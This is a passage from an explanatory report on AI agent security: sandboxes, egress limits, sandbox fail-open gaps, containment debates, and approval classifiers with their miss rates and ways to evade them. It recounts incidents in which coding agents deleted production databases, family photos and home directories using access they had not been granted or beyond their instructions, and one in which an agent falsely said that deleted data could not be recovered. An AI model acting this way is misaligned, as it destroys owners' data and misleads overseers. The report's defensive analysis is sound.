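If this kind of isolation holds, it protects both properties for everything outside the sandbox, so a script can neither read nor alter the other files on the clinic's computer. It does not restrict what the script sends over a permitted connection. *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (Geiger, 2026) compares two products. NVIDIA's OpenShell can stop data from leaving but can't stop an attack on the kernel, while Red Hat's OpenShift sandboxed containers isolate the kernel but don't filter the network.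 The article appears on Red Hat's own site and recommends combining the two products, but the threats do differ. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) argues that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent with advanced hacking skills.

A virtual machine also hides the agent from the people who protect the computer. Companies considering Cowork asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't see inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. At the clinic, the virtual machine that keeps the script away from the billing records would also keep security software from detecting what the script does to the schedule.

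A sandbox used for weeks can collect passwords, copies of old documents and leftover programs. NVIDIA recommends deleting and rebuilding it regularly, or creating a new one for each task, so that an intruder finds less to steal and a harmful file has less time to affect later work. The clinic has to save the finished schedule somewhere else first, because deleting the sandbox deletes everything the agent made there.

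### Correct output is outside NVIDIA's scope

NVIDIA notes that its guidance does not address "inaccurate or adversarially manipulated output" from AI tools, which it treats as the user's responsibility. At the clinic, such output would include a regrouped schedule with a wrong time and a false summary caused by an injected email.

The exclusion is reasonable for a guide to running code safely. An operating system can enforce that a script writes only to `schedule.csv`, but it cannot determine when Martin's appointment really is. A clinic could therefore follow every rule in the guidance and still have no check on whether its data are right. The rules provide integrity only in Biba's narrow sense, and mostly for files outside the workspace. For the schedule itself, the clinic still needs to compare patients, doctors and times before and after the edit.

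### When the sandbox doesn't start

A sandbox can also fail by never starting. GitLab uses Anthropic Sandbox Runtime, which needs certain other programs and operating system permissions. If the runtime is missing or can't create the sandbox, GitLab by default runs the agent anyway. The log shows a warning, but none of the network rules apply, so the agent can contact any address the machine can reach.

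The choice favours availability, since the job still gets done. However, an administrator can set up a careful egress list that has no effect. The agent may still finish its task normally, so the result may give no one a reason to check the log.

GitLab now lets administrators turn on a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". If the sandbox is unavailable, the job then stops with an error, and individual projects can't turn the requirement off. Engineers call stopping in this way *failing closed* and carrying on without protection *failing open*.

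GitLab documents a gap in this setting. The setting checks for the sandbox command in the environment where the job runs. A project that supplies its own software image or setup script controls which program that command runs, so it could pass the check with a substitute that isolates nothing. This breaks the condition that nobody inside the boundary may alter the monitor. GitLab advises administrators to also restrict such jobs from outside, for example with a firewall on the machine that runs them.

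NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, from August 2026, proposes that when a control is missing, the system should move to a safer state that its owner approved in advance. For systems that people depend on, that may mean continuing with fewer functions, since stopping is not always the safest response. If the clinic's sandbox fails, the agent could still show the receptionist incoming emails without running scripts or changing appointments.

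### Are better walls enough?

In July 2026, agents under evaluation reached external systems that their developers had not meant them to reach. This led to an argument between security engineers and AI alignment researchers, who try to give models the same goals as their users. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) discusses the argument in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* and says he is mainly refereeing other people's views.

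The security engineers hold that companies know how to build working sandboxes but didn't do it properly. Their best argument is that, as Green reads the evidence, OpenAI's main security team looked after products, while the failures happened in research, where no security team had clear authority to overrule the researchers. In August the company was still writing rules on who could stop a run. If nobody has seriously tried containment, its failure is weak evidence about what good containment could achieve.

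*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes a similar view and adds an advantage of explicit rules. If the owner of a sandbox removes some permissions and changes nothing else, everything the old policy prohibited remains prohibited:

if new policy ⊆ old policy, then whatever the old policy refused, the new one refuses

Retraining a model offers no such assurance, because a change meant to correct one behaviour may affect others.

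The alignment researchers reply that an agent needs a lot of access to be useful, so its sandbox must have openings. Green compares the result to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate, through which visitors and packages pass all day. He quotes an engineer from OpenAI's agent security team, who describes training environments with hundreds of tools, downloads, internet access and connections to other computers. Thousands of researchers keep changing these environments, and any change may undermine the assumptions behind the security measures. Sealing everything off would also spoil some tests, because the agent could tell it was being tested.

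Someone therefore has to monitor what goes in and out of the sandbox, and there is too much traffic for people to read. Green expects companies to use a second, cheaper model to monitor it. But anyone who distrusts the agent then has to trust the second model, which brings back the problem that the sandbox was meant to avoid. He cites an observation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. When its analysts used an OpenAI model to review transcripts of agents' behaviour, the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent under review. Green advises treating this evidence with caution.

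Green agrees with the security engineers that the companies did containment badly, and with the alignment researchers that doing it well won't be enough. These views are compatible because the first explains past failures, while the second predicts a limit on what containment can achieve. How close an agent comes to that limit depends on its job. The clinic's script needs one folder and no internet connection, so the clinic can restrict it far more tightly than OpenAI can restrict an agent in training. But the agent as a whole still needs the inbox and the appointment table, so a sandbox can't block its access to either.

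Green fears a swarm of agents that never leave their sandboxes and do exactly what they are told by a person who had no right to give the orders. As evidence, he cites OpenAI's finding that its agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents". His example of a well-protected product is Muse, Meta's personal assistant, which runs in a container, can't read its users' credentials, and has to submit its actions to safety checks outside the sandbox. He still expects such protections to eventually let through a *worm*, a message that takes over one agent and makes it pass the message on to the next.

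This is a prediction. Green notes that OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on such messages, but that nobody has yet seen a worm of this kind in the wild. The clinic's agent could spread one. Suppose an email tells it to cancel Friday's appointments and forward the same email to a hospital, whose agent also reads incoming mail. The clinic's sandbox allows access to the mail server and the appointment table because the agent uses both every day. Both agents could follow the instructions without making any request that their sandboxes would refuse. A strict action policy based on labels would block the cancellation and the forwarding, but it would also block patients' genuine requests.

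## Destructive actions that stay inside the boundary

An agent can do serious damage with access it is supposed to have, even when nobody is attacking it. A sandbox controls which requests a program may make, but it doesn't check what an allowed request does to its target, and the harm depends on that. When the clinic's script tries to write to `schedule.csv`, the sandbox allows it, whether the script is regrouping the week's appointments or replacing them with an empty file.

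A *destructive action* deletes, overwrites or disables something and can't easily be reversed. It can stay within the sandbox's rules in four ways:

- *The valuable data are in the permitted workspace.* The clinic opens the schedule to the agent for editing, and the same permission lets the agent ruin it.
- *A remote service obeys a valid credential.* A credential is a key or token that makes a service accept a request as authorised. If another company hosts the appointment table, that company's computers carry out the deletion, and the clinic's sandbox doesn't control them.
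- *The agent mistakes one system for another.* The clinic keeps a test copy of its table for trying out changes. The agent means to empty the copy but is connected to the real table.
- *A permitted edit does its damage later.* The agent changes a script in its workspace, and a week later the receptionist runs that script on the real table, outside the sandbox.

### How PocketOS lost its database

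The best-documented case involves a valid credential and a mistake about which system it would affect. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the following sequence in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

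1. Task. The agent was doing a routine job in the *staging environment*, a version of the system where programmers try out changes before customers get them.
2. Obstacle. A credential didn't match. The agent set out to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a block of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked for a deletion.
3. Token. The agent needed a token for Railway and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
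4. Call. The agent sent Railway a single command containing the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's number.
5. Deletion. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the *production* database, the one PocketOS's customers were using. The deletion took nine seconds.
6. Backups. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old.

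The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the command and the token found on the user's machine but disputes two other points. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's design didn't make the right choice obvious. He also says that the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on Railway's website, but that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site.

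Railway would have held the same deletion for 48 hours if it had been made through the website, and the customer could have cancelled it during that time. Deletions made through Railway's API, the interface for programs, had no such delay. Railway's staff already knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for any copy of a volume from before the evening of 13 April, and an employee answered that the 48-hour delay applied only to deletions made through the website. Railway extended the delay to its API after the PocketOS deletion.

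### The date, and how much came back

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened the previous afternoon, and he placed it one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. A report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

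Reports also differ on how much data PocketOS lost. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, describes a permanent loss of about three months of data, and Techzine writes that recent months could not be fully recovered. Both match the situation when Crane wrote his post. What an owner loses for good depends on the copies that survive:

permanent loss = data the action removed ∖ data in copies it did not reach

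On Saturday, the only surviving copy Crane knew of was three months old. Railway then recovered the rest of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April post announcing the recovery and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Railway has an interest in reporting a full recovery, but Crane had contacted lawyers about the loss and had little reason to play it down, so full recovery is the best-supported account.

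The "30 hours" in many reports is how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his post. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive getting in touch with Crane. Leib dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday, so PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days.

### What could have stopped the deletion

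The table applies three of the measures discussed so far to the PocketOS deletion. "Source label" means the strict action policy, which allows a consequential call only if trusted data led to it.

| Step | File and network sandbox | Local model | Source label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides to delete a volume | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| It reads the token | stops it if the policy forbids reading that file | no effect | no effect, because reading changes nothing |
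| It sends the deletion call | stops it if Railway's address isn't on the egress list | no effect | stops it if untrusted data has entered the context |
| Railway deletes the volume and its backups | no effect | no effect | no effect |

A limit on which files the agent could read would have been the simplest obstacle, but whether it would have worked depends on where the file was. Crane calls the file unrelated to the task, and Abdelwahab says only that it was on the user's machine. If it was in the project folder, a sandbox that gives the agent access to that folder would have let it read the token. If it was elsewhere, the sandbox would have needed a rule against reading outside the project to block the read, and some sandboxes don't have one by default.

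An egress list that left out Railway would have blocked the call, but if the agent needed Railway for its staging work, allowing that access would also have let the deletion through. The command went to Railway's general API address, and `volumeDelete` appeared only in the body of the request. To block the deletion while allowing other requests, a proxy would have had to read the body and recognise the operation.

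Running the model on PocketOS's own computers wouldn't have changed the call or Railway's response to it.

Labels would have prevented the deletion only by accident. As far as the two accounts show, the agent relied on the company's own systems and files, which would carry a trusted label, so the action policy would have allowed the call. The policy would have blocked it if the agent had happened to read a public web page earlier in the session. A finer label might have limited the token to domain changes, but somebody would have had to write that rule, and the people who stored the token didn't know it could delete anything.

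PocketOS had written rules for its agent. Crane says they prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, and the model quoted such a rule when he asked it for an explanation. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This text is weak evidence of what caused the deletion because, as Live Science points out, the model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. Many reports nonetheless call it a confession. The quoted rule was either in the model's context or a plausible version that the model produced. In either case, the written rule could not block the call.

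### A code freeze that the agent could break

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose product builds and runs software for its users. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system should change. According to Fortune (2025), the agent still deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The freeze evidently left the agent's access to the live database in place. Blocking the command would have required changing the database's access settings, though a person might understand such a freeze as a loss of permission. A sandbox with the same access would also have allowed the command.

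Vanlightly adds in *Remediation* that the agent told Lemkin the database could not be restored, but he tried anyway and it worked. The agent's report of the damage was false, and if Lemkin had believed it, he would have given up recoverable data. After an accident, the owner should check the storage service directly before accepting an agent's claim that data is gone.

Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, gives a one-sentence account of a similar case at Amazon. It says Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to delete and rebuild a production environment, which caused an outage of AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on Amazon's cloud. To do that, Kiro must have had permission to delete the environment. Docker doesn't describe those permissions, so readers can't tell from its account how much of the blame belongs to the agent's choice and how much to the access people had given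 it.

### Family photographs and unsaved work

Venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. As Docker retells it, he allowed the agent to delete only temporary Office files. The agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. It used terminal commands, which don't move files to the Mac's Trash. Davidov recovered the photographs from iCloud, which keeps copies of deleted files for 30 days.

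Cowork's virtual machine could have worked as designed and still allowed this deletion if the photographs were in a folder that the user had opened to the agent. Davidov's request limited the agent to temporary files, but the sandbox restricted access only by whole folder.

Programmers can lose work in the same way even when no file is deleted. Git, the usual program for keeping versions of code, stores a version each time the programmer *commits* the changes. Anything written since the last commit may exist only in the working files, and some git commands overwrite those files with an earlier version. yurukusa's *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* collects three reports from April and May 2026 in which Claude Code destroyed uncommitted work with such commands. A coding agent has to be able to write to these files, so the sandbox doesn't block the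 commands.

Agents can also delete far more than they were meant to because the computer interprets a command differently from how it reads. In December 2025 a user asked Claude Code to clean up an old project. According to the user's post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, the agent ran this command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first part means "delete these folders and everything in them, without asking". The first three names are folders in the project. The last, `~/`, stands for the user's *home directory*, which holds their documents, settings and stored passwords. In another report that Docker found, Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder literally named `~`. When it later tried to remove the folder, the computer replaced the symbol with the address of the home directory and deleted that instead.

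The CyberSec Guru describes a 2026 case at The Mythic Society, which makes digital copies of historical inscriptions around Bengaluru. The project's director asked Claude Code to clear an application's cache, which holds temporary files the application can recreate. Because of a mistake with quotation marks, the command deleted the project's data instead. Quotation marks show where a file path begins and ends, so a misplaced one can change what a command deletes.

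A sandbox restricted to the project folder would have prevented the loss of the home directories. More evidence for this comes from July 2026, when several developers reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 had deleted files they wanted to keep. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, investigated a handful of the reports. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he says the deletions most commonly happened with full access on and no sandbox. The model tried to redefine `HOME`, the setting that holds the home directory's address, to point to a temporary folder, but then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

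Vaughan (2026) goes further in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, saying that none of the reported GPT-5.6 deletions happened behind Codex's sandbox or its approval steps. But "most commonly" allows for exceptions, and Vaughan could count only the cases that people had made public. These incidents show why a sandbox is worth having, but they provide little evidence about how sandboxes fail, since the users had switched theirs off.

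Docker uses the December deletion to advertise its own sandbox. It says the same command run there would erase the workspace but leave the rest of the Mac intact, and the user could restore the workspace from the project's stored code. That would recover only code already committed and stored elsewhere, so the user would still lose uncommitted changes and any photographs whose only copy was in the folder.

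Watching the agent isn't a dependable way to prevent damage. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, a user who noticed after ten seconds would already have lost thousands of files.

### A live database used as scratch space

In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to his personal website's database and let it run commands without asking. Antipov (2026) explains what followed in the Russian report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault").

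The site used Prisma, a program that keeps a database's structure in step with the code. Prisma stores each change of structure in a file called a *migration*. To compare two versions of the structure, it can replay the migrations in a *shadow database*, a temporary database that it empties first. The agent ran the comparison but gave the live database's address as the shadow database:

1. The agent asked Prisma to compare versions of the structure.
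2. Prisma treated the live database as temporary and emptied it.
3. Prisma began to rebuild the tables from the migrations in the project folder.
4. The migrations were out of date, so two tables didn't come back even in empty form.

The reset affected all 22 tables and removed users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. The developer restored most of the information from backups and other sources, but he had to rebuild and refill parts of the site.

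The command was called `prisma migrate diff`. "Diff" normally means a comparison, and a filter that looks for words such as "delete" or "drop" would not have flagged it. The command was dangerous because it was given the live database's address, which was valid but wrong for this purpose. A network sandbox could have stopped the connection only by blocking the live database, and the developer had deliberately connected the agent to that database.

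It would have helped to check the address in the command against a list of databases that Prisma may empty. The clinic could apply the same idea by giving its test table a marker that the real table lacks. Any program would then look for the marker before emptying a table, and stop if it wasn't there.

### An edit that waits

The agent doesn't have to run the harmful command itself. Suppose the clinic deletes appointments that are more than ten years old, using a script with this line:

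`delete rows where date < 1 October 2016`

The receptionist asks the agent to make the script easier to read. The agent rewrites it and accidentally turns the sign around:

`delete rows where date > 1 October 2016`

An agent changes one character in a script it is allowed to edit. The sandbox gives it no connection to the real appointments table, so it can't damage the table directly. But on the first of the month, the receptionist runs the script under her own name, and it deletes the last ten years of appointments and every future one.

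No rule about the agent's access would prevent this damage, because it happens later, through the receptionist's access. Hooks, the automatic commands in an agent's settings, can also cause delayed damage, but a sandbox can protect a few known settings files. It can't forbid edits to every script, because the clinic wants the agent to edit scripts. Labels wouldn't prevent the damage either, because no outside data influenced the edit.

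The clinic has to catch the error after the edit and before the script runs. A *dry run* carries out a command's calculations without making the change. Here it would show how many rows the script would delete. If that number is usually 300 and is now 90,000, the receptionist has a reason to stop. She could also run the script on a copy of the table first. Neither check would reliably catch a smaller mistake, such as a cutoff date one month too late.

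The old migrations in the Prisma case caused damage without anyone tampering with them. They had fallen behind the real database, and this did no harm until a command used them to rebuild it.

### The gap between the task and the access

In all these cases the agent could do more than its task required. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, a position paper from the security company Bluebear, give names to the two sides. An agent's *mandate* is what the available evidence shows it may do, including the user's instructions, the organisation's policies and any approved exceptions. Its *effective authority* is everything it can actually cause with its tools, credentials and connections, after subtracting whatever some control reliably blocks. One part of the problem is then a simple difference:

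excess authority = effects the agent can cause ∖ effects its mandate covers

At the clinic, Maria's email gives the agent a mandate to delete one row. If the table has 200 rows and the agent's delete tool accepts any row number, the agent has excess authority over the other 199.

A mandate isn't always this clear. Salomon and colleagues classify a proposed effect by whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it, or leaves its status unknown. PocketOS's rule against unrequested destructive commands contradicted the deletion. But if the receptionist says "tidy up the calendar", nobody can tell from those words whether the agent may merge two appointments that look like duplicates. They send unknown cases to review and don't treat them as violations. That seems right, but someone then has to review the cases that vague instructions leave unknown.

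The paper's main example caused no harm. Three developers on one team had turned off the confirmation step for their agents' commands because it slowed them down. Their computers also held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a whole table, on production systems. Both were temporary tables that the developers had recently created and planned to rebuild. The review found that the deletions matched the intended work and that the company had lost no production data.

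Both deletions were within the mandate, so excess authority alone doesn't explain the concern. According to the paper, there was also no control that would have distinguished a temporary table from a critical one before the command ran. The outcome was good because the agents chose the right tables. With the same settings, a different task could have led to the loss of a critical table.

Salomon and colleagues therefore want companies to record the arrangement itself as a weakness, and to keep the record open until someone narrows the access, adds a control or formally accepts the risk. An alarm for each `DROP TABLE` would go off twice here, and a reviewer would correctly dismiss it both times. The same alarm would miss `volumeDelete` at Railway and `prisma migrate diff` on the personal website, although all three commands can destroy a database. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak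 (2026) similarly argues from a database incident that the possible damage depends on what the agent can do, and that a warning in its prompt does not reduce it.

The evidence for the example is limited because Bluebear reconstructed it from confidential records it hasn't released. According to the paper, the case also can't show how common such arrangements are. The developers had a real reason for their settings, since constant confirmations interrupted their work. If the company made production access read-only by default, as the paper suggests, the developers would have to request extra access or build their temporary tables elsewhere. The proposal is still sound where a mistake could destroy data the company can't replace, because a few minutes of delay would do much less harm than losing the data.

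### Why incident reports give no rate

Nobody can calculate from these stories how often agents destroy data by mistake. A rate needs two numbers:

rate = harmful destructive actions ÷ all destructive actions

Public reports give an incomplete count of accidents and no count of sessions. Three reports of lost git changes in two weeks could mean three accidents in 3,000 sessions or in 30 million. The higher rate would be alarming for anyone who uses such an agent every day, while the lower one would make the accident very rare.

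The count in the numerator is unreliable in several ways. A user who loses a home directory may post about it, while someone who loses ten lines of code may just rewrite them. A clinic might not notice a missing appointment until the patient arrives. Users can also blame the agent for something another program did. Harmless near misses are rarely noticed, and Bluebear's two table deletions became known only because someone reviewed the logs.

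The number of entries in an incident database is also an unreliable measure of how many accidents happen. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) covers several developers' experiences. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) covers a single company, but each counts as one entry. The PocketOS entry's AI-generated summary still lists "significant data loss", although Railway restored the data. These records are useful for learning how accidents happen, but a rise in their number could reflect more accidents, more users or more press attention.

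Companies that run agents could use their own logs to count irreversible actions, including those nobody complains about. They would first have to decide which actions are irreversible, and the text of a command often doesn't show this. Before Railway changed its API, customers could cancel a volume deletion made on the website but not one made through the API. Replit's agent said a deletion was permanent, but Lemkin could undo it.

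Even an accurate share of irreversible actions wouldn't show how often an agent causes harm. Suppose the clinic's agent takes 5,000 actions in a month, and 50 of them, or 1%, can't be undone. Of those 50, 49 might be emails that the patients wanted, and the last might be the deletion of Martin's appointment, which can't be restored because someone else has taken his slot. To tell them apart, someone has to find out what each person asked for. Bluebear needed the agents' settings, the session records, the database logs and a review of the developers' work to establish that its two table deletions were harmless.

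## Approval by people and by classifiers

Bluebear's reviewers used the logs to judge the two table deletions afterwards. An approval step requires a similar judgement before the action runs, usually within seconds and with much less information. With a *permission prompt*, a person makes that judgement. Some programming agents now use a *classifier* instead, which here means a second language model that decides whether the action may go ahead.

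Approval determines whether an action may run without anyone confirming it, while a sandbox limits what the action can reach once it runs, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. A person who saw `volumeDelete` in a permission prompt might have stopped PocketOS's agent, even if the sandbox allowed traffic to Railway.

### Fixed rules first, then a reviewer

Anthropic has documented this procedure in detail for Claude Code. In its *auto mode*, a classifier makes most of the decisions that would otherwise go to the user. Anthropic launched the mode in March 2026, as Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default for most subscribers in August. When the model requests an action, Claude Code goes through these steps and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

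1. Fixed rules. Users and companies can write rules for particular tools or commands. A *deny* rule blocks the action, an *ask* rule brings up a permission prompt, and an *allow* rule lets the action run.
2. Actions treated as safe. Claude Code runs most actions that only read something, and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. Review. The classifier decides on almost everything else, including most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).
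4. Refusal. If the classifier blocks the action, the model receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

There are exceptions at each step. Edits to hooks and settings files go to the classifier even when the files are in the project folder. Claude Code also recognises many commands that would delete a home directory or a whole disk. In a terminal, it asks the user about these commands even if an allow rule matches, and refuses them if nobody answers within two minutes. Anthropic warns that this check misses some commands and doesn't replace a sandbox.

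Fixed rules are predictable, but they match only the text of a command. Microsoft cautions that a match doesn't prove the command's effects are safe. Even a narrow allow rule can let through a destructive command that whoever wrote the rule didn't foresee, so Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier. Auto mode always suspends the broadest allow rules, such as one that permits any Python program, because otherwise the classifier would never review the commands that can do the most damage.

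Users can choose how much of this procedure applies. The table shows the main modes in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Mode | What runs without review | Who decides on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | reading | the user |
| Accept edits | reading, plus edits and common file commands in the project folder | the user |
| Auto | reading, and most edits in the project folder | the classifier |
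| Don't ask | reading, and whatever the user approved in advance | nobody, because Claude Code refuses it |
| Bypass permissions | almost everything | the user, for a few exceptions |

The clinic could use the same order for its own agent. A deny rule would forbid emptying the appointment table, lookups would run without approval, and each deletion would need approval from the receptionist or a classifier.

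### What reaches the classifier

Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. It leaves out the results of the tool calls and everything the agent wrote to explain itself.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why the classifier doesn't see the agent's own messages or tool results. The agent's messages could mislead the classifier, for example by arguing that the user had already approved a deletion. An attacker's text enters the conversation through tool results, so leaving them out keeps that text away from the classifier. A separate check scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious text. When Anthropic included both the messages and the results, the classifier became worse at detecting unauthorised actions. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages,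 leaving only the tool calls, the classifier missed even fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up.

At the clinic, the receptionist types "deal with this morning's emails", and the agent later asks to delete row 212. A classifier of this kind would receive the instruction and the request, but not Maria's email or the contents of row 212, so it couldn't tell whether the row was Maria's or Martin's, or whether anyone had asked to cancel.

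Anthropic sorts the classifier's rules into hard blocks, soft blocks and exceptions to the soft blocks. Together they work like this:

block = hard rule or (soft rule and no exception and no explicit request)

In auto mode, users can't override the built-in hard rule against sending private data to outsiders. Soft rules cover deleting data, and they don't apply if the user has asked for that exact action. The defaults therefore protect confidentiality more strictly than integrity. This makes sense because people often want an agent to delete something, but it means that protection against unwanted deletion depends on how well the classifier interprets the user's request.

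Anthropic wants the classifier to interpret requests narrowly. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. The same caution would have helped when Maria asked whether a later appointment was available and the agent deleted the one she had. But she asked by email, and the classifier would not have received the email.

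Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've reviewed this", and the classifier should then block matching actions. The limit holds only while that message remains in the transcript, and Claude Code may remove it when shortening a long conversation. Jason Lemkin's code freeze at Replit was a limit of this kind, and a deny rule would have been firmer.

### Two stages and their errors

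The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block an action, it evaluates the action again, this time reasoning before it answers. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions when it introduced auto mode.

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real actions | Dangerous actions missed, of 52 real ones | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 synthetic ones |
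|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. The 52 dangerous actions came from Anthropic employees' own sessions, in which the agent went beyond what the employee wanted. The 17% rate is only about nine of these actions, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

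In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It might, for example, treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a *pull request*, a proposed change to shared code) as permission to overwrite history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

### How Codex divides the work

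OpenAI's coding agent Codex relies first on its sandbox. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex may change files and run commands in the workspace but has no network access, and it needs approval to go beyond these limits. It also needs approval to use any outside tool labelled as destructive, which helps only if the tool's maker has labelled it correctly.

The user can answer these requests or leave them to Auto-review, a second Codex agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, choosing this reviewer gives the main agent no additional permissions. The table compares the two products, and its information on Codex comes from OpenAI's spring 2026 documentation.

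| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | most actions other than reading and project edits | an action that would leave the sandbox, or a tool call that needs approval |
| What the reviewer receives | user's messages, standing instructions, tool calls | user's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and relevant results |
| After repeated refusals | asks the user after three in a row or 20 in a session | stops the current turn after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews |

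Codex's reviewer receives tool results, so it could see that job "abc123" appeared in a list. It can also run its own lookup, though it rarely does. The disadvantage is that text planted by an attacker can reach the reviewer too.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. A person would have had to answer prompts for the other 720, but an automatic reviewer handled them instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three.

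The reviewer refused 90.3% of the harmful actions in invented cases where an agent oversteps its instructions. It refused 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection when the attacker wanted to run code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed. Even so, the reviewer was better at preventing disclosure than at preventing deletion and tampering.

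The reviewer also never examined the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. If the clinic's agent regrouped `schedule.csv` in its workspace and changed a patient's appointment time, Codex would save the file without the reviewer checking the change.

### Why people stop reading prompts

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, puts the figure at 97%. The company suspects that many users click without reading, an effect called *approval fatigue*.

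The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove this. If only one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single actions. That suggests people pay more attention to plans, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

The steps people take to avoid prompts provide better evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. About 62% had used bypass mode, which turns off nearly all checks, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues found something similar at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users let Codex run any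 command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox.

The interruptions can therefore weaken security as well as take up time. A receptionist who has to confirm 80 harmless lookups each morning may turn the prompts off, and then the agent could also delete Martin's appointment without approval.

### The planted command

To measure how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the vendor recorded each tester's decision. Anthropic then tested the classifier on the same commands.

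The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier caught 937, or 89%. Subtraction from Anthropic's totals gives the overlap:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the person and the classifier could each have vetoed a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. A tired person reviewing commands after the classifier would have stopped very few that it missed.

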